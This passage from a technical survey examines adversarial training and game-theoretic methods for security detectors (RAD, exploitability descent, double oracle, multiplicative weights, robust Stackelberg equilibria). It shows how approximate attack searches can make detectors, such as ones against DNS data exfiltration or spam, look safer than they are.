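The ten-class example has no two-class equivalent, because with two classes cross-entropy and the margin rank attacks in the same order. But neither includes the reward, so an attacker who maximises either one against detector A will choose an upload of 2 or less, which the detector never inspects, and miss the payoff of 5.6 from an upload of 8. Giving the attacker a separate objective is still useful here, provided that objective is the true payoff.

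### Retraining on every attack found so far

The basic loop discards each attack after one update, so the detector may become vulnerable to that attack again. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. The game still has a unique equilibrium, which is robust.

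Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, keep all the old attacks. Their algorithm, RAD, works with any classifier and almost any model of the attacker:

1. Train a detector on the original data and all attacks collected so far.
2. For each malicious example, compute the attacker's response to this detector.
3. Add every response that is not already in the collection.
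4. Repeat until there is nothing new to add.

If every feature is 0 or 1, there are finitely many possible attacks, so RAD must eventually stop. In Li and Vorobeychik's tests it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

Li and Vorobeychik prove that the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial loss that any detector of the same type could achieve. Adversarial loss is the detector's loss on benign examples and on the attacker's modified versions of the malicious ones. When RAD stops, the training data already contain the attacker's response to the final detector for every malicious example. The training loss therefore includes that detector's adversarial loss, plus the loss on older attacks, which cannot be negative. So the training loss is also an upper bound on the adversarial loss of the detector that RAD returns, even if step 1 did not find the best possible weights.

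The bound can be loose. If RAD has collected 12 attacks for one malicious email and the detector has a loss of 0.1 on each of them and on the original, that email contributes 1.3 to the training loss but only 0.1 to the adversarial loss. Removing or reweighting old attacks to correct this imbalance would void the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that the attacker's best response is unique and computed exactly. With an approximate attack, RAD stops when the algorithm finds no new attacks to add, even though a better attack may be missing from the training data. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge this limitation, which applies equally to Jurečková and colleagues' repeated retraining against MAB-Malware.

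For detectors without a tractable best response, Li and Vorobeychik use a coordinate-greedy search. It picks a feature at random, makes the change that most improves the attacker's objective, and repeats. They run it from L random starting points and write p_L for the chance that the result is still suboptimal. With B malicious examples, the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − p if we add

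B p_L + ½ [ℓ + √(ℓ² + 8B p_L ℓ)], where ℓ = ln(1/p),

to the training loss and count the adversarial loss in classification errors. With 1,000 malicious examples, p_L = 1% and p = 5%, the correction is about 19 errors. If p_L is 50%, it is about 556, which makes the bound almost useless.

In the tests, p_L fell quickly with only a few restarts. But measuring p_L requires the true optimum, which is not available for a large network. The formula also assumes that the search fails independently on different examples, but if a neural detector has one narrow weakness that the search cannot find, the search may fail on hundreds of examples at once.

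Li and Vorobeychik compared RAD with a mixed-integer program that computes the optimal linear detector. RAD performed nearly as well on spam and handwritten digits. It also handled thousands of features, while the mixed-integer program handled only dozens.

### Exploitability descent with a cap on false positives

In RAD, the training loss sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms, whereas Petrova and colleagues build a strict limit on false alarms into the loop. Their algorithm, EDA, adapts exploitability descent, an existing method that repeatedly updates a strategy against its opponent's best response. EDA trains a small neural network for defenders who see only total activity.

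In each round, EDA estimates the best response with the random starts and hill-climbing described earlier. It then holds this action x fixed and takes a gradient step to reduce

−average of log c(f) + λ(Φ(c) − φ).

The average runs over the totals f that the defender might observe if the attacker plays x. Φ(c) is the detector's current false-positive rate and φ is its cap. The reward R(x) does not appear because it is constant once x is fixed. The logarithm gives a stronger gradient when the detector almost always misses the attack. The attacker maximises the true payoff while the defender minimises a surrogate, so EDA already divided the objectives as Robey and colleagues later recommended.

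After each step, the multiplier λ rises if false positives exceed the cap and falls if they are below it. Successive detectors therefore alternate between too many false positives and too much exposure. EDA's final detector randomizes between two of them. Suppose one has a 3% false-positive rate and allows the attacker a payoff of at most 70, while the other has a 7% rate and allows at most 50. An equal mixture has a 5% rate and allows at most 60. This bound holds if 70 and 50 are the attacker's true maximum payoffs, but EDA has only estimates of them.

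On artificial data, Petrova and colleagues compared EDA with their grid-based linear program, which needs a coarser grid as the number of features grows.

| Features | Grid steps per feature | Time for linear program | Time for EDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 80 | 5.6 seconds | 62 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 31 minutes | 99 minutes |
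| 10 | – | over 24 hours | 3.5 hours |

Computing the attacker's best response took more than 93% of EDA's time with three features, and an even larger share with more.

With one or two features, both methods produced similar detectors. To test more features, Petrova and colleagues first let the defender observe the attacker's action exactly, so that they could compare both methods' detectors with the near-optimal closed-form detector. With five features, the linear program's detector allowed the attacker over 15% more than the closed-form detector did. EDA's detector allowed an average of 6.46% more, even with 20 features.

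The second figure is probably too low. Petrova and colleagues estimated the attacker's payoff from random samples, 2,000 per feature, without hill-climbing. The closed-form detector gives the attacker the same payoff over a wide range of actions, so sampling measures its worst case well. Against a network, the attacker's payoff can have narrow peaks that 40,000 samples in 20 dimensions would miss.

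When the defender saw only the total activity, EDA's detectors were again less exploitable than the linear program's. With three features and false positives capped at 5%, the linear program's false-positive rate on new data averaged 6.69%, compared with 5.54% for EDA. A coarse grid is especially bad for the defender here. A large cell contains many benign events, so the cap forces a low inspection rate throughout it, and the attacker can choose the most valuable action in the cell.

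### Stealing data through DNS queries

In their final experiment, Petrova and colleagues use 20,000 real queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into numerical ones. An intruder can smuggle data out of a network by encoding pieces of it in the names they look up. The defender groups queries to the same domain over 20 seconds and measures their total length, their total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The attacker's reward is length times entropy, which approximates the amount of data stolen.

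They compared EDA with four standard anomaly detectors, all with a false-positive cap of 5%. The last column follows from the other two.

| Detector | Attacker's best expected payoff found | Reward of that action if undetected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
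| K-nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

An informed attacker could gain 46% more against the best classical detector than against EDA, a figure Petrova and colleagues round to 50%. EDA and the isolation forest catch the attacker's best action against each equally often, but the best action against EDA is worth much less to the attacker.

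Each of these payoffs is the best of 30,000 random actions, so they could all be too low. Petrova and colleagues checked the estimate for EDA by repeating it 10,000 times, and the results ranged only from 58.37 to 58.75. If the 300 million samples were independent and spread evenly, they had about a 95% chance of finding a set of better attacks covering just one hundred-millionth of the feature space. A large attack gap is therefore unlikely in this experiment, and any gap for the classical detectors would only increase EDA's advantage. The comparison assumes that the attacker can produce any combination of the three features, and it does not include another adversarially trained detector.

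With 20 features, the same 300 million samples would have only about a 1% chance of finding a set of better attacks that spanned 30% of every feature's range.

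## Equilibria computed from approximate responses

EDA ends by randomising between two detectors. Other methods build a mixed strategy over many detectors, often training each new one against attacks that the earlier ones missed. In these methods, the attack algorithm supplies the attacks, and the analyst treats its failure to find a better one as a sign that the game is solved.

### Why analysts mix detectors

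Suppose the defender uses detector c_i with probability p_i. The attacker's expected payoff from action x is

u(p, x) = Σ_i p_i u(c_i, x).

The expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of the mixture. If the detectors and attacks come from finite lists, a linear program can find the best mixture exactly, even if every detector is a neural network. Training a single network is not guaranteed to find the best weights, because the payoff is not linear in them.

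In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) use this property to avoid local equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy slightly. They study generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. Computers store weights with limited precision, so each side has a finite, though enormous, number of possible networks. In a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is a true equilibrium, because a player with a better option anywhere can gain immediately by giving it a little probability.

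The player still has to find that option, and mixing networks doesn't make the attacker's search easier. The mixture acts as a single detector with output Σ_i p_i c_i(x), and this average can have more peaks and valleys than any single network.

### The double oracle method

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the double oracle method in 2003 for games with too many strategies to list. It solves a series of small games:

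1. Start with one detector and one attack.
2. Compute the attacker's payoff for every listed detector against every listed attack, and solve this matrix game by linear programming.
3. Find the attacker's best response to the resulting mixture of detectors, and the defender's best response to the mixture of attacks.
4. Add any response that improves on the current mixture and return to step 2. If neither side has one, stop.

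In this example, an intruder can steal data through Dropbox, email or DNS queries, and the theft is worth 5, 10 or 4 respectively. Each of the defender's three detectors inspects everything on one channel and nothing on the others. The method starts with the Dropbox detector and the Dropbox attack.

| Round | Detectors in the small game | Attacks in the small game | Value of the small game | Response to add |
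|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropbox | Dropbox | 0 | Email attack, worth 10 |
| 2 | Dropbox | Dropbox, email | 10 | Email detector |
| 3 | Dropbox, email | Dropbox, email | 3.33 | DNS attack, worth 4 |
| 4 | Dropbox, email | All three | 4 | DNS detector |
| 5 | All three | All three | 3.64 | None |

The final mixture uses the email detector 64% of the time, the Dropbox detector 27% and the DNS detector 9%. All three attacks then have an expected payoff of 3.64.

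The responses also bound the value of the full game. In round 3, the attacker's best response is worth 4, so the value is at most 4. The defender's best response to the attack mixture allows the attacker 3.33, so the value is at least 3.33. An analyst can therefore stop early and know how far the current solution might be from the true value.

The upper bound requires an exact best response. If the attack algorithm never finds the DNS route, the method stops in round 3 and returns a value of 3.33, with upper and lower bounds that appear equal. But the attacker can get 4 against this mixture, and no mixture of the three detectors could limit the attacker's payoff to 3.33. If the algorithm finds only the Dropbox route, the method stops in round 1 and returns a payoff of 0, although an email attack would yield 10.

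A weak search for detectors makes the solution worse, but it doesn't make the reported guarantee false, as a weak search for attacks can. For example, if the defender never finds the DNS detector, the method stops in round 4 with a value of 4. A better result is achievable, but the guarantee is valid because no attack on the resulting mixture is worth more than 4.

### Experiments with three kinds of detector

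Šilhavý (2019), in *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, tested the method on a game in which the defender sees the attacker's action exactly and a caught attacker gets nothing. The mixture may flag at most 1% of benign events on average. This adds one constraint to the linear program,

Σ_i p_i φ_i ≤ 0.01,

where φ_i is the false-positive rate of detector i. The starting list must include a detector that flags nothing, because otherwise there may be no mixture that satisfies the cap.

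The thesis gives an exact method for computing the game's value for a given set of benign events. A defender who cares only about those events can flag everything else, so the attacker has to copy one of them. One test used ten benign events with a single feature, and the reward equalled that feature. The most valuable event was worth 1.551. Flagging it with probability 0.1 uses the entire false-positive cap, so the game's value is 0.9 × 1.551, or 1.396. The resulting detector would be useless on new data, but the game's value gives a benchmark for the double oracle method.

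Šilhavý's attack search evaluates a grid of 100 points per feature and then climbs from there using a gradient method. In a two-feature test, its largest error relative to a slower search that alternates random jumps and local climbs was 0.0635 on a reward scale of 0 to 10. Šilhavý considered this error negligible.

On the one-feature game, however, the grid search produced an impossible result. With decision trees as detectors, the method stopped after 169 rounds and reported a value of 1.052, when the true value was 1.396. One of the trees flagged everything around the most valuable benign event except a gap about 0.00001 wide. The grid points were about 0.1 apart, so the search missed the gap. With the benign events added to the search's candidates, the method reached 1.396 in 41 rounds.

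Without the exact benchmark, the run that stopped at 1.052 would have looked like the more successful one. Another run in the thesis's tables, with support vector machines, three features and a two-peaked reward function, also ended suspiciously low, at 0.751 when the true value was 0.871. The method stops when no new attack gains more than 0.05, which explains less than half of this difference. The search probably missed a better attack here too.

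The table gives the lowest final value that each kind of detector reached with two features.

| Reward function | True value | Decision trees | Support vector machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.003 | 2.376 |
| One peak | 6.224 | 6.224 | 6.318 | 6.835 |
| Two peaks | 0.921 | 1.191 | 0.921 | 4.598 |

The neural networks did worst. They were small, with one hidden layer of up to 20 units, and were slow to train. In an early version, the defender added the first network that did better against the current attacks than those already on the list. This network often caught every attack but also flagged many benign events. If the mixture can flag at most 1% of benign events, a network that flags half of them can have at most 2% of the probability, so adding it hardly changes the mixture and the method stops. Longer training prevented these failures, but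 the final values were still too high.

The order of responses can also matter. With support vector machines and the two-peak reward, the method reached a value of 0.921 after 104 rounds when both sides responded in every round. When the two sides took turns, the defender responded only to the newest attack, and the method stopped after 8 rounds at a value of 5.0. On the linear reward, however, taking turns cut the running time by almost a third.

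The method did not scale well in this implementation. With five features, a grid of 100 points per feature has 10 billion points, and storing their coordinates takes about 200 gigabytes. Šilhavý concludes that the implementation can handle only games with fewer than four features. The final mixtures usually contained fewer than ten attacks but tens or hundreds of detectors, and the attack search has to evaluate every detector at each point it tries.

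### Resource-bounded equilibria

Oliehoek and colleagues replace the exact best response with a resource-bounded best response, which is the best of the strategies that a player's algorithm can return. The algorithm may be unable to return some strategies, for instance because gradient ascent gets stuck or runs out of time. A pair of mixed strategies is a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if neither player finds an improvement when it runs its algorithm once against the other's mixture. The idea first appeared in *GANGs*, an earlier version of the work by Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017).

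The double oracle method computes such an equilibrium using approximate responses. If the responses are deterministic, the method must eventually stop, because there are finitely many possible responses and it never discards one. It can also use random restarts or better attack algorithms developed later without changing the definition of the equilibrium.

To connect this to the usual definition of equilibrium, suppose the attack algorithm always returns an action a that is within ε of the best response. Let p be the final mixture of detectors and q the final mixture of attacks. Since a does not improve on q,

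u(p, q) ≥ u(p, a) ≥ max_x u(p, x) − ε.

The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the defender. Neither side can therefore gain more than ε by switching strategies, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

The theorem takes ε as given. In the example with the missing DNS route, the attack algorithm returns an action worth 3.33 when the best is worth 4, so ε is at least 0.67. But the analyst can't detect this gap from the output, which would be the same if the DNS route did not exist.

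Random responses can also cause the published stopping test to end the method too early. The test adds the two sides' gains and stops the method if the sum is not positive. Suppose a new attack gains 0.3, but a badly trained new detector does 0.4 worse than the current mixture. The sum is −0.1, so the method stops even though the attacker has found an improvement. The proof rules this out for deterministic responses. Oliehoek and colleagues used random starting weights in their experiments, where they ran the method for a fixed number of rounds and discarded responses that did not help.

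Exploitability was then measured by training new networks against the finished solutions. On a simple artificial data set, even small networks could exploit an ordinary GAN, while the mixture had almost no measured exploitability, even against larger networks. A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the result for the ordinary GAN is more conclusive than the result for the mixture. The measured value can even be negative, which is impossible for true exploitability, when the new networks do worse than the strategies they were meant to beat.

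In *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues restrict the attacker more explicitly. The attacker chooses weights for a fixed list of attack methods, and the defender does the same for a fixed list of detectors. The paper approximates the equilibrium by Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which weights to try next. Even an exact solution would cover only the listed attack methods, so the defence could still be vulnerable to others.

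### An attacker who only climbs

In *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020) specify which attacks a limited attacker can find. The attacker follows a continuous path from the current action. At each point, either the payoff must be rising at a rate above ε, or its slope must be increasing at a rate above √(Lε), where L limits how quickly the payoff's curvature can change. The second option lets the attacker leave flat points that are not peaks. The payoff may never fall faster than ε.

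The greedy maximum is the highest payoff the attacker can reach by a path along which its payoff keeps rising. In a greedy adversarial equilibrium, the attacker is approximately at a local peak, and no small change by the defender would substantially lower the greedy maximum. The defender therefore accounts for the attacker's response, even if the attacker needs a long series of improvements to reach it.

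This avoids a problem with definitions that allow both sides only small moves. Suppose the payoff is sin(θ + x), where the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses x. The attacker moves to a peak, where the payoff is 1, and the defender then changes θ to lower it. If the allowed moves are large enough to matter, the two sides keep moving forever, so no local equilibrium exists. A defender who considers the greedy maximum sees that the attacker can climb back to 1 after any change, so has no reason to move. Here, 1 is also the true value of the game.

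A tiny change in the defender's strategy can open a path to a much higher peak, making the greedy maximum jump. Mangoubi and Vishnoi handle these jumps by averaging over small random changes to the defender's strategy and treating any increase in the greedy maximum as no change. They prove that an approximate equilibrium always exists if the payoff is bounded and its curvature changes smoothly. Their algorithm finds one in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of dimensions and the required precision.

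This is consistent with the hardness results, because a greedy maximum can be far below the true one. On detector A, the greedy maximum from x = 1 is 2, while the true maximum is 5.6. Detector A does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness conditions, but rounding off its corners slightly would leave the valley in place.

The equilibrium still holds if the attacker uses a randomised method, as long as it stops at a local peak. Mangoubi and Vishnoi acknowledge that the equilibrium may fail against methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a lower payoff to keep exploring. Random restarts cause the same problem. The guarantee is therefore useful only if real attackers are limited in the way the model assumes.

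### How attack error enters the multiplicative-weights bound

The multiplicative-weights method makes the effect of an inexact attack easy to calculate. It keeps a fixed list of N detectors and adjusts their probabilities:

1. Give every detector a weight of 1.
2. In round t, divide the weights by their total to get the mixture p_t, and run the attack algorithm against it to get x_t.
3. Multiply the weight of each detector c_i by e^(−η u(c_i, x_t)), so that detectors that allow the attacker a high payoff lose weight.
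4. After T rounds, return p̄, the average of the mixtures used.

Assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let B be the total payoff, over all T attacks, that the best single detector on the list would have allowed. That detector's final weight is e^(−ηB), so the total weight is at least this large. The total starts at N. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, each round multiplies it by at most e^(−η u(p_t, x_t) + η²/8). Therefore

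e^(−ηB) ≤ N e^(−η Σ_t u(p_t, x_t) + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives

(1/T) Σ_t u(p_t, x_t) ≤ B/T + ln N/(ηT) + η/8.

With η = √(8 ln N/T), the last two terms add up to √(ln N/(2T)).

Now suppose that every attack is within δ of the best response to the current mixture. The payoff of any action x against p̄ is its average payoff against the mixtures p_t, which cannot exceed the average of the best responses. That average is at most δ above the left-hand side of the inequality. B/T is the lowest payoff that any listed detector allows against an equal mixture of the T attacks, so it cannot exceed V, the value of the game with these N detectors. Hence, for every x,

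u(p̄, x) ≤ V + √(ln N/(2T)) + δ.

For 10 detectors and 1,000 rounds, the square-root term is 0.034. If δ is 0.1, the defender's mixture is guaranteed to be within 0.134 of optimal. Running 100,000 rounds reduces the square-root term to 0.0034 but the total only to 0.103, because δ does not shrink with more rounds.

For the bound to hold, δ only has to be the average error over the rounds. If the attack is exact in half the rounds and falls short by 0.2 in the other half, δ is 0.1. The analyst can't calculate this average from the run, because that requires the true best responses. B/T is easy to compute, though, and is a lower bound on V even if the attacks are poor. The run therefore shows how much an attacker can be sure of getting against the best mixture of these detectors, but it gives no upper bound on V unless the analyst can bound δ.

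*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) proves a similar result for proportional errors. If each response achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible value, the mixture of responses achieves the same fraction in the worst case, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Exact responses do not guarantee a fast solution

The square-root term grows slowly with the number of detectors, N, but the method has to update N weights in every round. A detector with 100 yes-or-no settings has 2^100 possible versions. About 30,000 rounds would reduce the term to 0.034, but updating 2^100 weights even once would take far too long.

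Exact best responses reduce the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium, but only to a limited extent. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) consider games in which each side has N strategies and can find an exact best response to any mixture in a single step. They give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in time roughly proportional to √N, compared with N without best responses, and prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For the detector with 100 settings, √N is still about 10^15.

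This is a worst-case result for games without useful structure. The double oracle method often needs only a small share of the possible strategies. But in general even a perfect attack algorithm would not guarantee that an analyst could solve the game quickly.

### Measuring the cost of an inexact attack

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, ran multiplicative weights with both exact and approximate attacks. The defender chooses among five image classifiers, and the attacker randomises over small changes to each image. The attacker wants to fool even the classifier that does best against this mixture.

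For linear classifiers, the attacker can compute the exact best response. Five classifiers and three classes give 3^5 = 243 possible combinations of predictions. Each combination corresponds to a convex region of images, so a convex program can find the smallest change that reaches it. The attacker discards the regions that are out of reach and, from the rest, chooses the one where the fooled classifiers have the largest total probability.

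This becomes impractical with many classifiers. The paper describes the best-response problem as NP-hard, but its theorem covers the slightly different problem of finding a change that causes exactly a given loss. In the networks of linear classifiers built for the proof, one small change fools them all, so the best response is easy to find. However, the closely related problem of choosing a point that satisfies as many linear inequalities as possible is known to be NP-hard.

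The approximate attack runs 40 steps of PGD on a surrogate loss. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier for each image, averaged over 100 images that all five classifiers originally labelled correctly. The linear classifiers distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, and the neural networks classify ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
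| Attack on the averaged classifier | 55% | 55% |
| One exact response to an equal mixture | 30% | – |
| One PGD response to an equal mixture | – | 36% |
| 30 rounds with PGD | 52% | 24.2% |
| 30 rounds with exact responses | 16.8% | – |

On the linear classifiers, replacing PGD with exact responses reduced accuracy from 52% to 16.8%. A defender who relied on PGD would have overestimated how secure it was to randomise among the classifiers. A single exact response also lowered accuracy more than 30 rounds of PGD did. Part of the difference may come from the surrogate loss, which the PGD version also used to update the classifiers' probabilities.

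PGD looked much stronger on the neural networks, where repeated rounds reduced accuracy from 36% to 24.2%. But there is no exact attack for comparison, so 24.2% is only an upper limit on the accuracy the defender could maintain on these images against the best attacker. Some published defences that randomise over networks have since failed against stronger attacks.

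## How attack error changes the conclusions of the game

An analysis using an approximate attack still produces a value for the game and a recommended detector. In a zero-sum game, the approximate attack can only make a detector look safer than it is, and the attack gap limits the harm. When the two sides value attacks differently, the approximate attack can also make a detector look less safe than it is, and the attack gap no longer limits the harm.

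### A bound on regret in zero-sum games

Let W(c) be the attacker's true maximum payoff against detector c, and let Ŵ(c) = u(c, A(c)) be the payoff of the action that the attack algorithm returns. The attack gap is

g(c) = W(c) − Ŵ(c).

This is never negative, provided the attacker could carry out the returned action. Let c\* be a permitted detector with the lowest W, so that W(c\*) = V, the value of the game. The analyst looks for the lowest Ŵ(c) instead. Call that estimate V̂ and the detector that produces it ĉ. Then

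V̂ ≤ Ŵ(c\*) ≤ W(c\*) = V.

The first step holds because V̂ is the lowest estimate for any detector, and the second holds because no attack can beat the maximum. The analyst's estimate of the value is therefore never too high.

The defender's regret is the extra damage from deploying ĉ instead of c\*. Since W(ĉ) = V̂ + g(ĉ),

W(ĉ) − V = g(ĉ) − (V − V̂) ≤ g(ĉ).

The analyst can bound the regret by bounding the gap only at the detector they plan to deploy, because the error always has the same sign. If loss estimates could be too high or too low by up to ε, the regret could reach 2ε, because the analyst might underestimate the loss from a bad detector and overestimate the loss from a good one.

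The regret is also at most g(ĉ) − g(c\*), because Ŵ(ĉ) cannot exceed Ŵ(c\*). Regret therefore comes from gaps that differ between detectors. If the attack fell short by exactly 1 on every detector, the defender would understate the value by 1 but still choose the right detector.

The proof assumes that the analyst finds the lowest Ŵ, but training a neural network does not guarantee this. If training ends within η of the lowest estimate, the bound on regret becomes g(ĉ) + η. The final score then no longer bounds V in either direction. If a detector scores 4, V could be below 4, because better training might lower the score, or above 4, because a better attack might raise it.

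### Choosing the detector that the attack fails on

Suppose a defender can choose between two detectors. Detector A is the three-unit network on which the attacker's payoff peaks at 2 and again at 5.6. Detector B uses the exact formula max(1 − 3/x, 0), which limits the attacker's payoff to 3. About 95% of benign uploads are smaller than 2, and the other 5% are scheduled backups of size 8. Both detectors meet a false-positive cap of 5%.

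| Detector | False-positive rate | Payoff found by PGD from x = 1 | True maximum payoff | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 3.1% | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With small, shrinking steps, PGD stops at the lower peak on A. On B, it climbs until the payoff levels off at 3. The analyst therefore chooses A, which seems to allow less theft and raises fewer false alarms. The true damage is 5.6 and the regret is 2.6, within the gap of 3.6. Randomising between the detectors would not help, because any chance of using A lets the attacker get more than 3 by uploading 8.

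The choice would have been safe if the analyst had shown that the gap on A was less than 1. A's true damage would then have been below 3, and B's was at least the 3 that the attack had already found.

This mistake becomes more likely with more candidates. Suppose the best of 100 detectors allows the attacker a maximum payoff of 4 and the other 99 allow 5. On each detector, independently, the attack finds the true maximum 95% of the time and otherwise returns an action worth 2. On the 99 worse detectors, the attack falls short of the true maximum by an average of only 0.15. But about 94% of the time, the analyst will score at least one of them at 2 and the best detector at 4, and so choose a worse detector on which the attack fell short by 3.

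Training a network compares far more than 100 detectors, and each update moves the network towards those on which the attack does badly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two very different ways for a flexible network to reach the lowest possible training loss against a one-step attack such as FGSM. The network can become robust to every allowed change, or a straight line can become such a poor approximation of its loss that the attack returns examples far from the worst ones.

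The paper also reports evidence of the second outcome. One-step attacks on networks trained this way produced examples that even undefended networks classified easily. Training had weakened the attack, so the low training loss was poor evidence that the networks could resist other attacks.

### Errors without a fixed sign

In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistake can only help the defender. This is not true in a general-sum game. Suppose an intruder can steal one of two files from a company that uses detector C:

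| Stolen file | Intruder's expected payoff | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | 5 | 1 |
| Medical records | 4.9 | 9 |

An intruder who plays the exact best response takes the price list, but one who accepts a payoff 0.1 lower takes the medical records, and the company loses nine times as much.

Suppose the company could instead use detector D, which limits its loss to 3 whichever file the intruder takes. If the analysis assumes a perfect intruder, the company chooses C, but when the intruder is slightly careless, it loses 9 instead of 3. If the intruder is perfect but the analyst's algorithm returns the medical records, the company chooses D and loses 3 instead of 1. An error of 0.1 by either the intruder or the algorithm can therefore lead the analyst to greatly underestimate or overestimate the loss under C.

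The company's loss can also jump when the detector changes slightly. If C inspected thefts of the price list a little more often, the intruder's payoff from stealing it might fall from 5 to 4.85. A perfect intruder would then switch to the medical records, so the extra inspection would raise the company's loss from 1 to 9. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) describes a similar problem for a leader who plans for the worst of the followers' possible equilibria. The set of equilibria is very sensitive to the leader's choice, and that choice is often only approximately optimal in practice, so many numerical methods may be invalid.

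The danger is smaller if the game is nearly zero-sum. Suppose the defender's loss never differs from the attacker's payoff by more than k. Compared with the exact best response, an ε-best response then raises the defender's loss by at most 2k or lowers it by at most 2k + ε. In the example with the two files, k is 4.1, so the bound allows an increase of 8.2, and the actual increase is 8.

### Pessimism about ties

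A pessimistic bilevel model assumes that an attacker with several best responses picks the one that harms the defender most. Brückner and Scheffer made the same assumption, but their convexity requirement left the attacker only one best response. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. Their attacker generates spam by choosing how often each of 1,000 words appears.

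Benfield and colleagues prove that this attacker can have several best responses, but the responses in their proof are different settings that generate the same email. They harm the defender equally, so the example does not show that pessimism makes a difference.

The solver looks for points where several slopes are zero, including the slope of the attacker's own objective, so it may return an attack that is not a best response. The results were very sensitive to the starting point, and starting the attacker with word frequencies from existing messages gave the most consistent results.

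To test the model, they trained logistic classifiers on the earliest 2,000 emails in a collection covering 1993 to 2007 and tested them on later years. Compared with ordinary training, their method generally did worse on emails from before 2002 and better on later ones. In every year from 2003, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's model for at least one of the amounts of generated spam they tried, but picking the best amount for each year after seeing the results overstates its performance. The test also measures how well a classifier performs on the spam people later sent, which may be far from a best response to that classifier.

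Even an exact solution to a pessimistic model would not protect the company with the two files. The model covers only targets that are tied for best, which excludes the medical records because they are worth 0.1 less to the intruder than the price list.

### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

The defender can instead plan for every response that is nearly the best. *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022) notes that a follower may rely on a heuristic and that the leader may not know which one. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) avoid modeling the heuristic. They let the follower choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the maximum, and assume it picks the one worst for the leader. It does not matter whether the follower's error comes from a poor search, a mistaken view of the leader's strategy, or a mistake in the leader's estimate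 of the follower's payoffs.

With δ = 0.2, the company must plan for the theft of the medical records. Its worst-case loss is then 9 with C and 3 with D, so it chooses D.

Gan and colleagues exclude actions that fall short by exactly δ, because including them can leave the leader without a best strategy. In their example, the leader must play a certain action with probability ξ > 0 to rule out a harmful response. The leader's payoff is 1 − ξ, which rises as ξ shrinks, but at ξ = 0 the harmful response becomes possible again and the payoff drops to 0.

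They also bound how much payoff the leader can lose through this caution in games with finitely many actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose that for each follower action, the leader has a strategy that makes that action better for the follower than every other action by at least Δ. If δ is less than Δ, the leader's guaranteed payoff is at most δ/Δ below its payoff against a perfect follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour.

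In the proof, the leader plays the usual optimal strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ and otherwise plays the strategy that makes the desired response better than the alternatives by Δ. On average, the desired response is then better by at least δ, so a follower whose errors are smaller than δ will still choose it. With Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the leader gives up at most 0.1.

The leader must change its strategy to get this guarantee. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary Stackelberg strategy guarantees at least 0.25 less than the robust one. The most cautious strategy, which assumes that the follower might do anything, also guarantees at least 0.25 less than the robust one.

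Finding a robust strategy is hard, even though these games have a fast algorithm when the follower always chooses a best response. Finding a strategy within 1/(2n) of the best is NP-hard, where n is the number of actions the follower has. Gan and colleagues' exact algorithm takes time that grows as 2^n, so it is practical only when the follower has few actions.

The δ/Δ bound does not apply directly to a neural detector with continuous features. If payoffs change smoothly, the attacker can always move to a slightly different action with almost the same payoff, so no action beats every alternative by a fixed margin and there is no positive Δ.

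Planning for a set of responses is still useful. Suppose an attack algorithm finds an action worth û to the attacker. Every exact best response is worth at least û, so it belongs to the set of all actions worth û or more. The defender's greatest loss over this set is therefore an upper bound on the loss from an exact best response. But finding that greatest loss requires another non-convex search, which may also miss it.

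### Quantal response

A quantal response model assigns a probability to every action instead of treating all near-best actions as equally plausible. The attacker chooses action j with probability proportional to e^(λU_j), where U_j is its expected payoff. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches an exact best response. The company's choice between C and D depends on which model it uses:

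| Assumption about the intruder | Expected loss with C | Expected loss with D | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 1 | 3 | C |
| Worst response within 0.2 of the best | 9 | 3 | D |
| Quantal response, λ = 10 | 3.15 | 3 | D |
| Quantal response, λ = 100 | 1.00 | 3 | C |

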